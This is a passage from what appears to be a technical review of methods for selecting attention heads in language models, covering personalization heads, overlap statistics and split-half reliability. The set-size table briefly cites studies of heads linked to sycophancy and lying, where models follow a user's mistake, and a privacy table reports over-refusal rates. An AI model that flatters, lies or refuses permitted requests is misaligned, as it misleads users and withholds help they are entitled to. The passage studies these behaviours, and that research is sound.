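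*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of heads that look up information in text and images, matched its random sets by layer. For each set of retrieval heads, it removed the same number of other heads from each layer, with three random draws, and tested on examples that had played no part in choosing the heads. Applied to every $K$, its measure of the effect becomes:

$$E(K) = \bar{r}(K) - t(K)$$

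Here $t(K)$ is the score after removing the top $K$ heads, and $\bar{r}(K)$ is the average score after removing the matched random sets. $E(K)$ stays near zero if the chosen heads are no more important than others in the same layers. It also shrinks when $K$ is so large that either removal ruins the output, so the curve is informative where the model still performs well after random removals.

For user profiles, the score should measure the profile's benefit. Otherwise, removing heads needed for fluent text would also produce a steep curve. Testing ten values of $K$, with one ranked set and five random sets at each, requires 60 masked models. Running these and the intact model with and without the profile takes $122N$ passes for $N$ examples, about an eighth of the computation needed for PCS in LLaMA-3-8B. Removing only the heads ranked 11 to 20 would also be useful. If the profile then lost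 much of its benefit, heads outside the top ten must matter too.

### Reported set sizes

The set sizes in the table do not all measure the same thing, and researchers chose several of them in advance. The sets from Izawa and colleagues, Poonia and Jain, and Jain and colleagues concern the character a model plays rather than its user.

| Study | Heads in the set | Share of all heads | What the number means |
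|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | – | Where accuracy levelled off when DPS amplified the heads |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 to 50 | 1.3–18.4% | Size chosen on calibration data for REPAIR |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 in Llama-3.1-8B; 10 in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B | 0.4%; 1.0% and 1.5% | Patching the set left 13.5 to 23.0% of the answers that had followed the user's mistake |
| Gupta and colleagues | 8 | 0.8–1.2% | Fixed size; patching reversed 69 to 92% of changed answers in three models |
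| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | 57 in Llama-3.1-70B | 1.1% | Heads linked to both sycophancy and lying; no clear effect when averages replaced their outputs |
| Genadi and colleagues | 32 in Gemma-3-4B | 11.8% | Fixed size, for comparing the attention of the highest- and lowest-ranked heads |
| Izawa and colleagues | 3 in one layer | 0.3–0.4% | Heads that stood out for all six personas |
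| Poonia and Jain | 12 in Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | Heads with strong effects when patched one at a time |
| Jain and colleagues | 10 in Gemma-2-9B | 1.5% | Fixed size; removal had 1.6 to 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a layer |

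## Whether the same heads are chosen for other users, tasks and models

A claim about a particular set of ten or fifty heads means little if repeating the selection would produce a different set. Researchers check for this by selecting heads twice, using different examples, users or tasks, and counting the heads that appear in both sets.

### Overlap and its chance level

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of heads in either set:

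$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two sets of heads is the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. It is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. It drops quickly as the sets diverge, because each mismatch adds a head to the denominator. Two sets of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. If they share eight, it is 8/12, or 0.67.

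Random sets overlap too. Two random sets of $K$ heads from a model with $H$ heads share $K^2/H$ heads on average, which gives an overlap of about:

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{K^2/H}{2K - K^2/H} = \frac{K}{2H-K}$$

In LLaMA-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of $K$ heads have an expected Jaccard overlap of 0.005 when $K$ is 10, 0.015 when it is 30, 0.05 when it is 100 and 0.33 when it is 512. An observed overlap therefore means little until we compare it with chance at the same $K$.

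*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) makes this comparison for circuits, the sets of components and connections that a method identifies as responsible for a behaviour. It measured how much circuits in GPT-2 small differed under different defensible analytic choices, such as how to ablate a component. The circuits had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. They were more stable than chance, but by less than the 0.27 alone might suggest.

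### Sets of different sizes from one ranking

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of preference heads they obtained at different values of $K$. The overlap rose with $K$, and they concluded that larger sets are increasingly stable and consistently keep the top-ranked heads.

Any fixed ranking would produce this rise. The top 10 heads are all among the top 20, so those two sets have an overlap of 10/20, or 0.5. The top 90 and the top 100 have an overlap of 0.9. In general, for $K_1 < K_2$:

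$$J(\text{top } K_1, \text{top } K_2) = \frac{K_1}{K_2}$$

Ranking the heads at random would give exactly the same values. The rise also depends on which values of $K$ the researcher picks. With sets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 heads, neighbouring sets have an overlap of 0.5, so the curve is flat.

The comparison tests stability only if Zhang and colleagues rescored the heads on new examples for each $K$, and they don't say whether they did. Readers could tell from the exact overlaps, because noise in new scores would push the overlaps below $K_1/K_2$.

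### Different heads or noisy scores

Zhang and colleagues also selected heads separately for each user and compared the sets. Most pairs of users had almost no heads in common. They conclude that preference heads are not shared globally, and that combining the sets would dilute each user's signal.

As with the per-user maps, noise could also produce this result. Each user has so few examples that two users' top-$K$ sets might differ even if the model uses exactly the same heads for both.

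A split-half test would help distinguish these explanations. The researcher randomly splits each user's examples in half, selects heads from each half, and measures the overlap between the two sets. The comparison between users should also use half of each user's examples, so that every set of heads is selected from the same amount of data.

| Two halves of one user's examples | Halves from two different users | Likely explanation |
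|---|---|---|
| High overlap | Low overlap | The users rely on different heads |
| High overlap | High overlap | The users rely on the same heads |
| Low overlap | Low overlap | The scores are too noisy to tell |

Zhang and colleagues report only the comparison between users, so their result is compatible with the top row and the bottom one.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, ran a split-half test on the effects of editing single heads in three small models. They edited one head at a time, removing the part of its output that points along the head's own value vector for the current token. They measured the change in loss on 64 documents and then on another 64, each 128 tokens long. Across heads, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. They call a correlation of at least 0.6 reliable and one below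 0.3 unresolvable, and warn against treating a weak association as absent when the effects are unresolvable.

Users have far fewer than 64 examples each. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a split-half correlation $r_n$, measured with $n$ examples per half, would change with $m$ examples per half:

$$r_m = \frac{(m/n)\,r_n}{1 + (m/n - 1)\,r_n}$$

The second row of the table applies it to ten documents per half. The third row shows the expected overlap between two users' top-30 sets in a model with 1,024 heads if the scores are normally distributed and both users rely on exactly the same heads.

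| | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation, 64 documents per half | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Predicted correlation, 10 documents per half | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Expected overlap of two top-30 sets | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

So at these noise levels we would expect overlaps near zero even if every user relied on the same heads. These figures are rough. Removing a whole head has a larger effect than removing one direction, and a few heads may stand out far more than a normal distribution allows. Both would increase the overlap. But a headline has perhaps a dozen tokens to average over instead of 128, which would reduce it.

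There is another reason to suspect noise. General heads, which help the model read any article or write any headline, can also earn a high Preference Contribution Score (PCS), and they should do so for every journalist. If the scores were accurate, the top-scoring heads for different journalists should therefore overlap a fair amount, even if each journalist also had some heads of their own. The overlap would be near zero only if the user-specific heads mattered more than nearly all the general ones, which seems unlikely because profiles improve headlines so little.

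More examples per user would settle the question, and LaMP's longer headline profiles, which average 287 articles, could supply them. At the speed estimated earlier, scoring every head for one of these journalists would take under three hours.

The researcher could also correct the comparison between users for noise by dividing the correlation between two users' scores by the geometric mean of their split-half correlations. Suppose two journalists' scores have a correlation of 0.12. If each journalist's split-half correlation is only 0.15, the ratio is 0.8, so the model probably uses much the same heads for both. If each split-half correlation is 0.80, the ratio is 0.15 and the heads are mostly different. The ratio becomes very uncertain when the split-half correlations are as low as 0.15. Basavaraj and Kumar use the same correction to compare a head's effect with a property of its output,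 and treat the result as a diagnostic.

The cosine between the head's output and its value vector had split-half correlations above 0.99 in all three models. The heads' activations were therefore much more consistent across samples than the effects of editing them. For users with little data, scores based on activations may be more repeatable than PCS, though they don't show that the model's output depends on the head.

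### Sampling variation in practice

The closest parallel to selecting heads for each user is Saha Roy's (2026) *Characterize Then Distill*, in which Qwen3-14B read hospital discharge summaries and chose the diagnosis codes that applied from a list of 5,651. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each character is a separate decision. Saha Roy scored each of the model's 1,600 heads by how much replacing its output with its average weakened the model's preference for the character it wrote, and estimated some of these effects from gradients. Saha Roy then subtracted each head's effect at positions where the model was not writing a code, which removes heads that affect everything the model writes.

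Saha Roy split data from 94 patients into random halves 200 times and selected the top 40 heads using each half's data. The two sets typically shared 35 to 38 heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.78 to 0.90), compared with one expected by chance. Head selection can therefore be highly reproducible in a 14-billion-parameter model when each half contains about 50 long documents and the method controls for general effects.

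Selecting heads for a single document was much harder. Each summary provided a median of only 19 decisions about a code's first letter, which indicates the broad clinical area. With an early scoring method that Saha Roy later abandoned, the sets of heads selected from two halves of one summary's decisions had a median overlap of zero. But the significance test usually selected no heads, so this zero reflects a lack of data, not a difference between heads. The abandoned score was also flawed because it measured whether a head's output pointed in a fixed direction, regardless of its effect on the decision.

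Saha Roy used the later score to compare heads ranked on one summary with heads ranked on all the summaries. The test was to copy the outputs of the top eight heads into a run on another patient's summary and measure how much of the original decision this restored.

| Decision | Decisions per summary | Restored by the summary's own top eight | Restored by the pooled top eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | About 19 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
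| Later characters | About 70 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

With 19 decisions, the pooled ranking worked better than the summary's own ranking, even on that summary. The summary's own ranking worked better with 70, but it had an advantage because it was tested on the decisions used to create it. If the same pattern holds for users, heads chosen using all users' examples could personalise better than heads chosen using a single user's ten examples. Zhang and colleagues could check this by testing both sets of heads on examples held back from each user.

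Even with so few decisions, some heads kept reappearing. Saha Roy listed the top 20 heads for each of 100 runs before subtracting general effects, as PCS does. Two heads were on all 100 lists, and four more were on at least 78. A head would appear on about one list by chance. This makes the near-zero overlap between users seem even stranger, since users who share a task should also share the heads it requires.

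Studies of circuits have found considerable sampling variation too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on simple grammar, name and number tasks. They repeated the selection of connections under three kinds of change to the data:

| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
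| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.56 |
| Generating new examples of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 |

They traced part of the variation to the effects themselves. When they measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging the exact effects over ten inputs would reduce the standard deviation to about 16 per cent of the mean, which is enough to identify a connection whose effect is much larger than the others, but not to rank connections with similar effects. Users' texts also vary much more than the templates used for these tasks.

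Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. For a set of ten heads, this allows only about one mismatch on average. They also found that choices made in the analysis could matter more than sampling. In one Llama model, changing both how scores were averaged and which replacement values were used produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09.

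Selections become more consistent with more data, but even 1,000 examples may not be enough for some methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 examples from a set of about 10,000. A standard gradient method selected noticeably different circuits from the four samples, and a modified method reduced the differences. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that the overlap between repeated selections rose steadily with the number of examples.

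A method can also select the same heads each time and still be wrong. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade text. In Gemma-3-12B, two halves of the data gave similar circuits for open-ended grading, but those circuits barely reproduced the model's behaviour. The split-half test therefore complements the ablation and patching tests but can't replace them.

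### Grouping similar users

Zhang and colleagues responded to the low overlap between users by selecting heads for groups of users. They do this in four steps:

1. Convert each user's past text into a vector with a sentence encoder, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Group the vectors by k-means clustering, which assigns each user to the nearest of several group averages. They choose the number of groups so that each has enough examples.
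3. Compute PCS separately for each group, which gives each one its own heads and weights.
4. Match a new user to the groups and run Differential Preference Steering (DPS) with the corresponding heads masked in the second pass.

The last step can use hard or soft routing. Hard routing uses only the nearest group's heads. Soft routing divides the user among several groups and masks heads in proportion to the user's share in each. If a user is 70 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in another, and all heads have equal weight, a head selected only for the first group loses 70 per cent of its output, while a head selected for both loses all of it.

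Hard routing did slightly better on LaMP's classification tasks, while soft routing gave more consistent gains on the writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger specialisation under hard routing and smoother control under soft routing. But soft routing also masks more heads, each less strongly. If two groups have 30 heads each and share none, soft routing masks 60 heads, compared with 30 under hard routing. The difference in results could therefore come from how many heads are masked and how strongly, both of which affect DPS regardless of which users the heads suit.

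Each group has many more examples than one user, so grouping should help whether users rely on different heads or their scores are merely noisy. To find out which problem grouping solves, a researcher could compare groups of similar users with random groups of the same size. If the random groups did as well, the benefit would come from having more data. Another useful comparison would be a single set of heads for all users. Zhang and colleagues describe neither comparison, and they don't report how much the groups' head sets overlap.

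The groups may also reflect subject more than style. A sentence encoder tends to place two sports journalists close together even if one writes puns and the other writes plain summaries. Heads selected for such a group could be those that help the model with sports articles. Computing the user-specific part $S(h)$ for each group instead of PCS would reduce this problem.

### Other tasks and policies

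In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues say they evaluated the stability of the head sets "across tasks and models", but the only results they present there are performance curves and the overlaps between head sets for different values of $K$. They don't report the overlap between heads selected for different tasks, so it remains unknown whether the heads that help with a journalist's headlines also help with a user's film tags.

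Overlap between tasks would be easier to measure than overlap between users, because each LaMP task has at least 12,000 examples. It could again be compared with the overlap between heads selected from two halves of one task's examples. With PCS, heads needed for fluent text would probably inflate the overlap between writing tasks. Running DPS on scholarly titles with the heads selected on headlines would also show whether those heads are useful on another task.

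Saha Roy's data include the top 40 heads for three kinds of decision: choosing a code's first letter, choosing its later characters, and distinguishing it from a similar code named earlier. Any two of these sets had 24 to 26 heads in common. Sets from two halves of the data for one kind of decision shared 35 to 38, so sampling noise can't explain the whole difference. The decisions shared a core of heads, but other heads were highly specific, including one that ranked second for distinguishing similar codes and 1,500th for choosing the first letter. The heads also varied with the prompt. When Saha Roy repeated the procedure with a shortlist of codes instead of the full list, the new top-40 sets had 31 or 32 heads in common with the old ones.

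For privacy preferences, Kim and colleagues tested whether one selection of heads could serve several policies. REPAIR selects heads separately for each of the four policies in P3Bench, while REPAIR-G uses one set of probes and the same heads for all four. The total number of examples is the same, so each policy supplies only a quarter of those used for REPAIR-G. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, where lower is better.

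| Policy | Over-refusal: REPAIR, REPAIR-G | Over-sharing: REPAIR, REPAIR-G | Policy error distance: REPAIR, REPAIR-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Max | 4.7%, 4.7% | 4.9%, 1.3% | 6.8, **4.9** |
| Contact-Open | 34.5%, 20.2% | 4.0%, 2.9% | 34.7, **20.4** |
| Health-Open | 30.9%, 24.4% | 10.0%, 9.7% | 32.5, **26.2** |
| Preference-Open | 13.9%, 21.4% | 9.1%, 6.6% | **16.6**, 22.5 |

REPAIR-G has a lower error distance than REPAIR under three of the four policies and shares less under all four. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heads generalise across policies. The improvement may also come from better probes, since training on several policies makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the question alone.

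A single set of heads could give good results across policies even if each policy, taken separately, would select different heads. Many different sets might work, and even random heads gave part of REPAIR's benefit in Qwen2.5-7B. Kim and colleagues scored every head under each policy, so they could report how many selected heads the policies share, but they don't. They also calibrated REPAIR-G on all the policies they tested it on. Selecting heads using three policies and testing them on the fourth would show whether the heads work for a user with new preferences.

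Selection was most consistent in the persona experiments of Izawa and colleagues, where the same three heads in one layer scored highest for all six traits. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads, which gives 3,276 possible sets of three, so chance can't explain the match. But when they steered the three heads one at a time, the head with the strongest effect depended on the trait.

The traits range from evil to passionate, so these heads probably help with adopting a character in general. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that largely the same heads responded to four kinds of hint about an answer, one of which was the user's opinion. Preference heads could also work this way, with the same heads passing on different content for each user. Activation patching between users could detect these differences even if every user had the same top-$K$ set.

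### Other models

Researchers can't use Jaccard overlap to compare heads in separately trained models, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Head 5 in layer 20 of one model has no particular relation to head 5 in layer 20 of another. Researchers can instead compare how many heads matter, how deep in the network they are and what they do.

Izawa and colleagues found the three persona heads about 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but less than halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Saha Roy repeated the medical experiment on a second model, QwQ-32B, and found a similar organisation with different heads.

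Izawa and colleagues found persona heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, instead of in one. They suggest that larger models have room to spread a function more widely. But these models also differ from the smaller ones in design, which could affect where the heads appear. Gemma-3-12B normalises activations at different points and mixes two kinds of attention, and Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks.

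Selections may also be harder to reproduce in larger models. Méloux and colleagues found more variation in the 1-billion-parameter Llama models than in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports lower split-half overlap for Gemma-3-27B than for Gemma-3-12B on two language-understanding tasks with equal amounts of data, but uniformly high overlap for the Qwen models. Selection was very stable in Saha Roy's 14-billion-parameter model, so size alone doesn't prevent reproducible results. Running one selection procedure on several sizes of the same model family, with a split-half test at each size, would separate the effect of size from those of design and noise.
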